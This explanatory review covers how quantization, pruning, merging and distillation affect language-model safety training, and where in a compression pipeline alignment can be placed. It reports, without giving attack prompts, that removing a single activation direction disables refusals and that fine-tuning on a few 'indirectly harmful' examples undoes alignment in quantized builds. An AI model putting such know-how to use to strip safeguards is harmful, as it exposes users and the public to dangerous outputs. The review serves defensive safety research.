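# Where Alignment Belongs Among Quantization, Pruning, Merging and Distillation

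## Quantization, pruning, merging and distillation, and the safety behavior they may change

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches the network to predict the next token. Alignment training then teaches it to be helpful and honest and to refuse harmful requests. The term covers supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

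Developers modify many models after training and before anyone uses them. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, pruning deletes some of them, merging combines the weights of several models into one set, and distillation trains one model to imitate another. Merging is meant to combine skills without more training, and the other three methods are meant to save memory and computing time. Developers usually check afterwards that the result still performs well on ordinary tasks. Kadadekar observes in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) that direct safety tests often come later, if at all.

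### From pretrained model to served build

The full path looks something like this:

pretraining → alignment training → merging → pruning or distillation → quantization → serving

Few models pass through every stage. Quantization is the most common, and Kadadekar describes it as part of the default deployment path for models that run locally or on a tight budget. Chhawri, Mahadik and Rooj (2025) followed a longer path in *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models*. They removed 30% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters (weights), then trained what remained to imitate a related 7-billion-parameter model, and finally rounded the result to 4 bits. In this section, the original is the full-precision model at the start of such a chain, and a build is a compressed copy that reaches users. One original can have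 many builds, often made by people who had no part in the original's alignment training.

Developers can add alignment training at almost any point in the pipeline. They can align the original model and leave the later stages alone, align the merged, pruned or distilled model just before quantization, or include examples of refusal in the data used for compression. The only exception is after the final rounding, when ordinary training no longer works because of the arithmetic of quantization.

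### Rounding the weights

Four bits can represent 2⁴ = 16 values. Suppose the weights in a small block lie between -0.30 and 0.45. Sixteen evenly spaced levels across that range are 0.75 / 15 = 0.05 apart. A weight of 0.12 rounds to the nearest level, 0.10, with an error of -0.02. The file stores only the level's number, which is 8 counting from 0, and the program that runs the model recovers the weight as -0.30 + 8 × 0.05 = 0.10. Rounding errors within the range are at most half a step, but they affect nearly all of the model's billions of weights.

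Each block of weights needs its own step and lowest level, and storing these takes extra space, which is why the number of bits per weight can be fractional. In MXFP4, a format that recent graphics chips support directly, blocks of 32 four-bit values share one 8-bit scale, so each weight takes an average of 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits, the figure that *CertiSum* (2026) gives. The related NVFP4 format has blocks of 16 and a finer scale, and takes 4.5 bits per weight according to *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025).

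A quantized file can use more bits per weight than its name suggests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the documentation of the *quantize* tool in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models, lists the "Q4_K_M" version at 4.89 bits per weight and the "Q2_K" version at 3.16. The 16-bit file of the same model takes 14.96 GiB, and the Q4_K_M file takes 4.58 GiB. According to *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), most llama.cpp deployments run quantized files of this kind, in a format called GGUF.

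Some methods also need calibration data, which are sample texts that they run through the model. They use the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes for a given input, to decide what to keep accurate.

| Format or method | How it works |
|---|---|
| GGUF k-quants | Groups weights in blocks of 256, splits these into smaller blocks with their own scales, and can use more bits for some parts of the model |
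| GPTQ | Rounds the weights of a layer in sequence and adjusts those still to come, to offset the error on calibration data |
| AWQ | Finds the weights that multiply large activations and rescales them before rounding, so that they lose less |
| MXFP4 | Gives 32 values a shared power-of-two scale and uneven levels (0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6) |
| NF4 | Spaces its 16 levels to suit weights that follow a bell curve |

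If the calibration texts contain no harmful requests and no refusals, nothing in GPTQ or AWQ specifically protects the weights that refusal depends on.

All of this is post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model, and the resulting file normally cannot be trained further. Training moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, but if the levels are 0.05 apart, a weight moved from 0.10 to 0.101 rounds back to 0.10. Common packed formats also do not support calculating gradients, which give the direction of each move, so Chhawri and colleagues conclude that any training has to come before the final quantization. Unpacking the file first does not restore the original weights, so a weight that was 0.12 before quantization comes back as 0.10. Quantizing an already quantized file again "can severely reduce quality", according to llama.cpp's documentation.

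Developers can get around this by freezing the 4-bit weights and training small full-precision matrices, called adapters, beside them. They can also use quantization-aware training before quantizing a model. This method keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, rounds them in each forward pass and applies the updates to the copy, so the weights adapt to the rounding. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) mentions that developers can train this way for a particular llama.cpp format and then deploy the result.

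### Pruning, merging and distillation

The finest-grained form of pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network. The simplest rule drops the smallest weights, but a small weight matters if it multiplies a large input. The popular method Wanda therefore scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input. A weight of 0.12 on an input of size 5 scores 0.60, so it outranks a weight of 0.40 on an input of size 1.

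Scattered zeros save little time on ordinary hardware, so other methods impose a fixed pattern. 4:8 pruning keeps four of every eight neighboring weights, and 2:4 pruning keeps two of every four. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, which leaves a smaller network with a regular shape. Removing them all at once reduces performance considerably, von Rad, Cao and Geiger write in *UNICOMP* (2026), a comparison of compression methods. Developers often follow structured pruning with healing, a short training run that restores lost abilities. Chhawri and colleagues used 500 chat samples to choose which neurons to cut and 1,500 for the healing. Healing on ordinary chat gives a model little or no practice in refusing requests.

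Merging needs no training at all. In the usual setting, which Song and Zheng survey in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), several fine-tuned models descend from one pretrained model. With θ₀ for the weights of the shared ancestor and θᵢ for those of each descendant, the merged checkpoint is

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ - θ₀)

Each difference θᵢ - θ₀ is what one round of fine-tuning changed, and λᵢ sets how much of that change to keep. When the λs add up to 1, the formula is a weighted average. For example, if a weight starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.16 in a chat model and 0.06 in a medical model, then with λ = 0.5 for both, the merged weight is 0.10 + 0.03 - 0.02 = 0.11. The same arithmetic applies to refusal as to any other skill. If only the chat model learned to refuse, the merged checkpoint receives half of the weight change that produced refusal when λ = 0.5.

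The shared ancestor matters because neurons have no natural order. Two networks from separate training runs can compute the same function with their neurons arranged differently, and averaging them mixes unrelated parts. Descendants of one model keep the same arrangement, and their weights stay close together. Song and Zheng show that the loss of the average of two models exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most (C/8)‖θ₁ - θ₂‖², where C is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss. The bound applies to one loss at a time, so a merged model that does well on medical questions may still handle harmful requests worse than the models it was made from.

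Distillation has a teacher and a student. In one version the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token, and training lowers the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p is the teacher's probability for token x and q is the student's. Suppose a harmful request leads the teacher to give 0.9 to a token that opens a refusal and 0.1 to one that opens an answer, while the student gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), about 0.23, and it reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Developers often add an ordinary next-token loss on reference texts; Chhawri and colleagues weighted that loss at 0.7 and the imitation term at 0.3.

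In the other version, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on the text, which works even when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable. When pretraining a new student would cost too much, developers prune the teacher and distill the full model into the pruned copy, which von Rad and colleagues describe as current practice. In every variant, the student trains directly on refusals only if the prompts include requests that the teacher refuses.

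### How researchers measure safety behavior

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, whether plain or disguised, that it complies with. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, often because they look harmful, as when a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program. Over-refusal needs to be reported separately from the refusal rate, because a model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless.

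*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) uses a typical set of benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 short, direct harmful instructions, and XSTest has 250 safe prompts that test for over-refusal. To test truthfulness, TruthfulQA has the model pick the true answer from among common misconceptions, and HaluEval pairs correct answers with invented ones. BBQ measures social bias with questions about people from different groups. Some questions leave out the information needed to answer, so the right choice is "unknown" and any other choice may reflect a stereotype.

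Other studies combine several safety measures into one score. Von Rad and colleagues use the safety score from the TrustLLM benchmark, which combines resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around refusal), refusal of misuse, and exaggerated caution. This score can stay the same when a model refuses more harmful requests but also refuses more harmless ones.

Even multiple-choice scores depend on the test procedure. A researcher can list the options by letter and see which letter the model picks, or compute the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. On HaluEval, the lettered test measured SmolLM2-135M's preference for the first option. Abbas and colleagues found that this very small model scored 97.5% with the correct answer listed first, 0.5% with it listed last, and 47.6% when they scored each answer separately.

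Refusal is harder to measure, because someone has to read the replies. A quick method is to search them for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Abbas and colleagues checked one such list of 30 phrases, applied to the first 200 characters of each reply, against human labels on 90 replies to AdvBench. It found a third of the refusals. One model family used typographic apostrophes, which the list did not contain, and some refusals began after a long preamble. A corrected version found 80%, and WildGuard, a language model trained to classify replies, found about 95% in nearly the same sample. The sample deliberately included many difficult replies, so these figures overstate the errors to expect in general. But *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports a similar problem in a sample drawn across 32 models. Keyword matching missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly indirectly worded ones, while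 GPT-4o as judge reached 94% accuracy.

Keyword lists and model judges give different results partly because they measure different things. A reply can open with an apology and then comply, which a keyword list may count as a refusal. If a reply is incoherent, a keyword list counts it as a failure to refuse, while a judge of harmful content counts it as safe. On one quantized build of Mistral-7B, Kadadekar found that the refusal rates from keyword patterns and from a model judge differed by 65 percentage points. Two model judges in that study agreed on 89.9% of all items but only 73.8% of those from TruthfulQA, and one was stricter about harmful content accompanied by disclaimers. Human labels also vary. The two annotators in the study by Abbas and colleagues agreed only moderately on what counts as a refusal (a kappa of 0.425, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

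Errors in detecting refusals are damaging when their rates differ between the original model and the compressed one. Let π be the true refusal rate, r the share of real refusals that a detector catches and f the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then rπ + f(1 - π). Suppose both models refuse 80% of requests and f is zero, but the compressed model's refusals are worded less conventionally, so r falls from 0.90 to 0.75. The measured rate drops from 72% to 60%, and a study would report a 12-point loss even though the true rate is unchanged. If r and f are the same for both models, a detector that beats chance can shrink a real difference but cannot create or reverse one.

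Shift and churn both compare a build with its original on the same prompts. Shift is the difference in a rate, such as the refusal rate, in percentage points. Churn is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction. If 10 of 100 prompts go from refusal to compliance and 8 go the other way, the refusal rate falls by 2 points, but churn is 18%.

### Why refusal may be fragile

The suspicion that small changes to the weights could damage refusal in particular comes from two 2024 findings. For the first, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared aligned models with the pretrained models they were built from. Alignment training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, and the two kinds of model differed much less after that. Refusals tend to open with a stock phrase, and even a pretrained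 model usually continues the refusal once that phrase is in place, so refusal depends heavily on the opening tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) later found that a model's internal signal of harmful content persists and strengthens deeper into a reply, although it shows clearly only at particular tokens.

The other finding concerns the activations, which at each step form a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in that space that largely controls refusal. Removing the component along that direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and increasing it made them refuse harmless ones. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language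 Models*, have since found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, though shifting the activations along any of them changes the refusal rate in nearly the same way.

Neither result shows that compression weakens refusal. Rounding errors are spread over all the weights without targeting any of them, so a refusal signal that runs along one strong direction might survive them fairly well. But an intact direction doesn't guarantee intact refusal behavior. Kadadekar found the direction almost unchanged in every quantized build examined, including some that refused far less than their originals. Audits of quantized chat models differ even on whether refusal goes up or down, according to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026).

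### Where alignment training could go

Researchers and developers have given three answers to the question of when to align a model. One is to align the full-precision model first, then compress it carefully enough to preserve what it learned from alignment training. Another is to align the model after merging, pruning or distillation, so that the training can repair any damage. The third is to build alignment into the compression step, through its calibration data or training objective, to protect refusal and honesty as the model shrinks.

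## The case for aligning first and compressing afterwards

Google and Nvidia both complete a model's alignment training before they quantize it. This order has the practical advantage that a single alignment run can serve many builds. *QUASAR* (2026), a paper on quantization-aware training, lists five 4-bit builds of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-4B, each from a different publisher, in formats that include GPTQ, AWQ, NVFP4 and GGUF. If alignment had to follow compression, each publisher would need a separate run. That would be hard to do well, because the training data of open models may be unavailable and public datasets are often worse (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues at Nvidia, *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, 2026).

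Training also works better at full precision. Besides wiping out small updates, rounding gives no usable gradient, because its output is flat except where it jumps from one level to the next. *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (2025) explains that quantization-aware training therefore has to approximate the gradient, for example with the straight-through estimator, which calculates it as if the rounding had not happened. A developer who aligns the original model first needs this approximation only for a short adjustment at the end.

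One original model is also easier to evaluate in depth than dozens of compressed builds. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes automated and human safety evaluations, on text and images, for the five sizes of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models. Google switched off its external safety filters for these tests to see how the models behave on their own, and found few policy violations. Human evaluation is slow, and repeating it for every file format would multiply the work.

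### Training a build to imitate its original

Aligning first helps only if compression preserves the alignment. Plain rounding doesn't guarantee this, because it includes no comparison of the rounded model's replies with the original's. A developer can instead combine quantization-aware training with distillation, using the aligned original as the teacher and a rounded copy of it as the student.

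Google made its quantized Gemma 3 models this way. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), it trained each model for about 5,000 steps to match the probabilities of the unquantized version. Google chose data to resemble the pretraining and post-training data, but does not say how many harmful requests the mixture contained. Rounding to Q4_0, a common 4-bit format, raises perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) reports that the training reduced this increase by 54%. Quantization shrank the weights of the 27-billion-parameter model from 54 GB to 14.1 GB.

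Google's *gemma 3 qat* collection contains both finished files and the trained weights before the final rounding, so other people can make their own builds. Google did the same for Gemma 4 and added a phone format that stores some parts of the model in 2 bits. In its announcement, *Gemma 4 QAT models*, Google describes the quality as higher than that of ordinary post-training quantization but gives no safety figures.

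Another Google model offers some evidence on where this step belongs. EmbeddingGemma 2 turns text, images and sound into lists of numbers for search, so it has no refusals that quantization could weaken. Google had quantized its predecessor during fine-tuning. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) moved quantization to the end. They fine-tuned at full precision, averaged two checkpoints from that run, froze the result and trained the 4-bit versions to imitate it. This took fewer resources and brought the 4-bit versions closer to the original on some tests. On English text, one of them scored 68.48 and the original 68.46. But finishing the model first didn't preserve every skill this well. On code, the same version scored 76.85 and the original 78.68, a loss of 1.83 points, compared with 0.77 for the predecessor.

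### Why Nvidia prefers imitation to repeated training

Nvidia uses the same idea for its NVFP4 format and calls it quantization-aware distillation. Xin and colleagues compared it with ordinary quantization-aware training, which teaches the rounded model to predict reference answers, as in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama Nemotron Super V1, a 49-billion-parameter model, both ways on about 0.3 billion tokens of its own fine-tuning data and tested both versions on 5,000 other samples.

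Ordinary training produced a build with a usual loss of 0.408, the same as the original, while the build trained by imitation scored slightly worse at 0.416. But the ordinary build's KL divergence from the original was 0.311, compared with 0.004 for the imitation build. The ordinary build predicted the reference answers as well as the original did but gave noticeably different probabilities. Xin and colleagues liken this to an additional round of post-training. That is a risk for an aligned model, since the extra round may contain little practice in refusing.

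The problem is worse for models trained with reinforcement learning. During this training, the model generates its own answers and learns from their scores, so the dataset usually contains prompts but no answers to copy. Repeating the training for a quantized model would mean rounding the weights both when the model generates answers and when it learns from them, and redoing any merges between stages. Xin and colleagues describe such quantized reinforcement learning as little explored.

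An easier option is to reuse the example answers from the fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning. The trouble is that ordinary training then pulls the model back toward those older answers. With imitation, the same texts only supply the context, and the targets are the probabilities of the finished model. The scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, show the difference (in percent):

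| Model | Original | Plain rounding | Ordinary quantization-aware training | Imitation of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super V1 (49B) | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Nemotron Nano V2 (9B) | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| AceReason Nemotron 1.1 (7B) | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |

AceReason owes much of its ability to reinforcement learning, and ordinary quantization-aware training left it 12.6 points worse than plain rounding did. Nemotron 3 Nano, another model with heavy reinforcement learning, showed the same pattern. On a model that had gone through only one stage of supervised fine-tuning, imitation and ordinary quantization-aware training did about equally well, so the advantage of imitation seems to depend on how complicated the original's training was. The original was also a better teacher than a larger relative, as Nemotron Nano V2 reached 71.5% with its own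 9-billion-parameter original and 69.8% with a 12-billion-parameter model.

Imitation needs relatively little data, between 0.3 and 6 billion tokens in these experiments, and the data can cover a narrow range of subjects. AceReason scored 62.0% on the mathematics test whether it trained on code alone or on code and mathematics together. Refusal might also carry over from texts that contain few harmful requests, but Nvidia did not test this. It tested mathematics, science, code, instruction following and similar skills.

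The low average divergence doesn't settle the question either, because refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. Suppose one token in every 1,000 opens a reply to a harmful request, and the build's probability of refusing there has dropped from 90% to 60%, a divergence of about 0.23, as in the earlier example. If the build matches the original everywhere else, the average divergence is 0.00023, far below the 0.004 that Nvidia measured.

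Very large models may not need any of this training, at least to keep their abilities. When Nvidia rounded the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 from its official 8-bit version to NVFP4, the model's score stayed at 80.0% on the 2024 AIME and fell from 95.4% to 94.2% on another mathematics test.

### Making refusal sturdier before compression

Developers can also prepare the original, so that its refusals depend less on the exact values of its weights. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, do this with zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the direction of an update without calculating a gradient. It nudges the weights θ a small distance β in a random direction v, then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the loss f on safety examples:

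g = v × [f(θ + βv) - f(θ - βv)] / 2β

If the loss is 0.34 on one side and 0.30 on the other, the update moves the weights toward the side with the lower loss. Because each update depends on the loss at nearby weights, the method tends to move the weights into regions where the loss is low all around. Rounding moves the weights a short distance, so a model in such a region should keep refusing after quantization.

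Zeroth-order optimization is too slow for the whole of alignment training. Liu and colleagues therefore ran 100 steps of ordinary training on safety data, followed by 10 zeroth-order steps. The extra steps took 152 seconds, against 1,147 for the ordinary ones, and about a third of the memory. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, at full precision and with ordinary 4-bit quantization of the weights. The attack success rates were:

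| Stage | Full precision | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 10.7% | 21.0% |
| After 100 ordinary steps | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| After 10 zeroth-order steps | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. The zeroth-order steps closed the remaining gap, but on 300 prompts the drop from 9.0% to 6.7% is a difference of seven replies. Ten more ordinary steps helped less, which suggests that the method matters, not just the extra training.

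A refined version updates only the layers where noise and rounding harm safety most. It left the 4-bit rate at 9.0%, but did better than the simpler version when the activations were also in 4 bits (12.3% against 14.0%). On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, 4-bit weights had not raised the HarmBench rate, so there was less to repair. Liu and colleagues also tested random noise in the weights and activations, but not pruned or merged models.

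Refusal can also depend on a small share of a model's neurons. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) addresses this weakness with a method that ranks these neurons by importance, freezes them and switches off the top fifth. It then trains the rest of the model to refuse, switching off another fifth every 200 steps until none is active. By then the model can refuse only by using other parts of the network. Finally, the method restores all the neurons, so the model has both the old basis for refusal and the new one.

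The training uses direct preference optimization on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. It lowers the loss

L = -log σ(β(Δ₁ - Δ₂))

where Δ₁ is the logarithm of the preferred reply's probability divided by its probability in a frozen reference model, and Δ₂ is the same for the rejected reply. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β here sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used 1,000 safety pairs, plus harmless examples to protect other skills.

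They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters against deliberate damage to refusal, scoring harmful replies from 0 (a refusal or nothing useful) to 1. The full method lowered the scores from 0.71–0.81 to 0.11–0.33. On Gemma-2-2B, the score fell to 0.23 with the full method, but only to 0.52 with the same training and no neurons switched off, and to 0.38 with them all switched off at once. The models also complied with fewer disguised requests. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average compliance across ten kinds of disguise fell from 48% to 18%.

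This did not come from refusing everything. Over-refusal on 100 harmless prompts rose from 2% to 4% on one model and stayed level or fell on the others. TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points, and scores on most other benchmarks changed by less than 4 points.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test ordinary quantization or pruning. Their method could plausibly help with structured pruning, because the pruning would be less likely to remove everything that refusal depends on. The case is weaker for quantization, because rounding changes the new neurons as well as the old ones. Of the two methods, only zeroth-order optimization has direct evidence that it helps with ordinary compression, and that evidence is limited to 4-bit quantization of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

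### Testing one model and shipping another

The main objection to aligning first is that developers test the original model, while many users run a compressed build. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a developer who tested only the released Llama model would have reported an attack success rate of 10.7%, about half the rate of the 4-bit build. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* similarly covers quantized models and safety evaluations, but gives no separate safety results for the quantized versions.

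Supporters of aligning first can reply that developers can compare each build with its original on the same prompts. This takes much less work than a full evaluation because it only has to find what changed. For the Llama build, it would have revealed a shift of 10.3 percentage points, which is enough reason to choose another format or train the build by imitation. The comparison requires an aligned original, which a developer who aligns only after compression does not have.

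This is a good reply when the same developer makes the original model and the build, as Google does with its Gemma files. It is weaker for builds like those of Qwen3.5-4B, because the original model's developer may never see them and each publisher has to decide whether to test them. A comparison can also miss damage that appears only on prompts outside the test set, and it cannot repair a build. If every format small enough for the user's device shows a large shift, the developer has to train the model further or not release the build.

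## The case for aligning the model after it has been changed

Some developers plan for that further training from the start. They prune, merge or quantize first, then do most of the alignment training on the weights that users will run. The 4-bit Llama build that complied with twice as many harmful requests as its original shows the appeal of this order. It had learned to refuse before its weights were rounded, and the rounding wasn't designed to preserve those refusals. A model that learns to refuse with the rounding already in place avoids that risk.

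The extra training adds less work than it might seem, because a heavily pruned model needs a lot of training anyway. Even a long distillation run may not be enough. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a public 4-billion-parameter Llama model that lost half its layers and then trained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the unpruned model. It kept about half of the original score on grade-school math problems and about a third on a programming test. The public checkpoint was saved right after distillation, and the paper suggests that good results may also require curated data and several stages of alignment. A developer who has to run those stages to make the model usable can add examples of refusal with little extra work, regardless of how ordinary healing affects refusal.

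A small model may also need to learn a different boundary between answering and refusing from the one that suited its larger parent. According to *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, Meta's model card for two small open models, systems built on smaller models have a different tradeoff between safety and helpfulness from those built on larger ones. A 1-billion-parameter model may, for example, be worse than its parent at telling a dangerous question from one that only looks dangerous.

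### Pruned models that developers align last

Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) describes this order for the 1B and 3B models:

Llama 3.1 8B → structured pruning → training on the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B → several rounds of alignment training

Each round consists of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (the model writes several answers and training uses the best) and direct preference optimization. Meta adds safety data at this stage, after the pruning. According to the model card, the data includes adversarial and borderline prompts, and Meta paid particular attention to refusals of harmless requests.

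*Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) also pruned and distilled a Polish model, from 11 billion parameters to 7.35 billion, and then repeated the larger model's alignment stages. It gives safety and instruction following among its reasons. The repeat was extensive, using about 20 million instruction and dialogue samples for supervised fine-tuning, 114,000 preference samples, and 143,000 samples for reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and logic.

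The French company Mistral pruned repeatedly. *Ministral 3* (2026) gives the sequence for its chat models:

24B base model → prune to 14B and distill → prune to 8B and distill → prune to 3B and distill → fine-tune each size with 8-bit rounding → online preference optimization

In the last stage, the pruned model writes two replies to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. Mistral found this especially useful against the model's own faults, such as replies that repeat forever, which the training automatically counts as the worse of the pair. A fixed set of another model's replies would contain few such faults. The same method could catch harmful replies that appear only after pruning, if the prompts include harmful requests and the reward model ranks refusals higher.

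Mistral's order is only partly "compress, then align", because some effects of alignment can reach the small model before its own alignment training starts. In Mistral's experiments, distilling from a teacher already trained with preference optimization gave better results than distilling from one with only supervised fine-tuning.

### Alignment training with the rounding in place

A finished 4-bit file can't store small updates, but developers can run the alignment stages as quantization-aware training and round the weights at the end.

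Meta's *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024) describes such a pipeline for the 1B and 3B models. It starts from the full-precision checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning:

another round of fine-tuning with simulated rounding → fine-tuning of adapters beside the frozen weights → direct preference optimization of weights and adapters together

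Meta used the same data as for the full-precision models, so the rounded model trained on the safety examples too.

OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models with their expert weights rounded to the MXFP4 format. In these mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The expert weights make up more than 90% of the parameters, and rounding them lets the larger model, with 117 billion parameters, fit on a single 80 GB graphics chip. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially about biosecurity, out of the pretraining data. During post-training, the same phase in which it rounded the expert weights, OpenAI also taught the models to refuse harmful requests.

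The Chinese lab Moonshot also used quantization-aware training in post-training for K2 Thinking, according to its Kimi site. Rounding the expert weights to 4 bits roughly doubled generation speed. Ordinary quantization often hurts such models because they write very long chains of reasoning. Moonshot reports all its benchmark results at 4 bits, so the scores apply to the model it serves. If a developer measures refusal the same way, the tested model is the one it deploys.

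Reinforcement learning is harder to combine with rounding, but *QATFactory* (2026) describes a working setup with two servers. The first keeps the full-precision weights and sends a rounded, low-bit copy to the second, which generates replies for automatic checkers to score. The first server then simulates the same rounding while calculating an update, applies the update to its full-precision weights and sends a new low-bit copy. The model therefore learns from replies that its rounded weights produced. The checkers suit tasks with verifiable answers, so training refusal this way would need a judge that can recognize a good refusal.

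*InfiX-V1* (2026), published in November, presents a model with 209 billion parameters whose post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning in separate domains, merging, and distillation from several teachers. The model was also trained in MXFP4, a low-bit format. In this kind of distillation, the student writes its own replies and learns from the probabilities the teachers assign to them. Distillation after merging could restore refusals that averaging has weakened, but only if one of the teachers refuses well and some of the prompts call for refusal.

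### Two orders for the same small models

Meta's 1B and 3B models also exist in versions that Meta quantized after all the alignment training. These use SpinQuant, which rotates the weight matrices so that extreme values do less harm when rounded. For calibration data Meta used a few hundred samples of Wikipedia text. The model card compares both versions with the original and with plain rounding (scores in percent):

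| Model and test | Original | Plain rounding | SpinQuant after alignment | Quantization-aware training, preference optimization last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 49.3 | 43.3 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| 1B, mathematics (GSM8K) | 44.4 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 46.5 |
| 1B, instruction following (IFEval) | 59.5 | 51.5 | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| 3B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 63.4 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
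| 3B, mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.7 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| 3B, instruction following (IFEval) | 77.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 | 75.9 |

The versions with preference optimization last did better on five of the six rows. The exception is instruction following on the 1B model, which counts somewhat against aligning last because instruction following is one of the main things alignment training teaches. The two versions also differ in their adapters and amount of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

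Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* states that the quantized models have the "same levels of trust and safety" as other Llama models because Meta trained and evaluated them with its own data. This claim covers both quantized versions, but the SpinQuant models had no safety training after quantization, so for them it depends entirely on the evaluations. The model card has no refusal rates for individual builds.

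### Repairing a finished build with Q-resafe

Someone who downloads a quantized model usually can't repeat Meta's pipeline. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a smaller repair. The paper first measures how much several quantization methods reduce the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. At full precision, these models complied with 0.3% and 9.2% of harmful requests from AdvBench.

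Three of the methods involve some training. AQLM compresses a finished model and then fine-tunes it, LLM-QAT trains all the weights with simulated rounding, and QLoRA trains adapters beside frozen 4-bit weights. Chen and colleagues gave each method ten training examples of one kind: ordinary chat, harmful requests with harmful answers, or "indirectly harmful" examples that contain nothing toxic but coax the model into obedience. The 4-bit Llama builds then had these attack success rates:

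| Method | Ordinary chat | Indirectly harmful examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

These figures support the claim that a later step can undo earlier alignment, even with harmless data. They are weaker evidence about the effect of rounding itself. With ordinary chat, the 8-bit builds did almost as badly as the 4-bit ones (15.1% to 41.7%), although 8-bit rounding is far more precise, so the training probably did much of the damage. The paper also contradicts itself in places. For LLM-QAT with harmful examples, the text gives 83.7% and the table 71.2%.

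In one comparison, a model quantized to 4 bits with AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning, complied with 17.4% of requests. Chen and colleagues also report 42.4% for AWQ under an attack that varies how the model samples its words. The full-precision Llama model complied with 25.1% under the same settings, so the increase was about 17 points.

The repair starts by giving the same prompts to the original and the quantized build. It labels the original's reply as preferred and the build's reply as rejected, so nobody has to write or rate answers. If the original is unavailable, another well-aligned model can replace it. Training then uses the preference loss from the previous section, with the unrepaired build as the reference model. At the start the repaired and unrepaired builds are identical, so the log-ratios for the preferred reply (Δ₁) and the rejected reply (Δ₂) are both zero and the loss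 is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the original's refusal and halves that of the build's harmful answer, then Δ₁ = 0.69 and Δ₂ = -0.69, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

Q-resafe changes only the weights that seem to matter most for safety. It scores each weight w by

I = |w × ∂ℓ/∂w|

where ℓ is the negative log-probability of a reply, and averages the score over the calibration data. The score estimates how much ℓ would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.10 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.05, for example, and outranks a weight of 0.40 with a gradient of 0.02, which scores 0.008. Because the ranking shifts during training, the method recalculates it every 1,000 steps.

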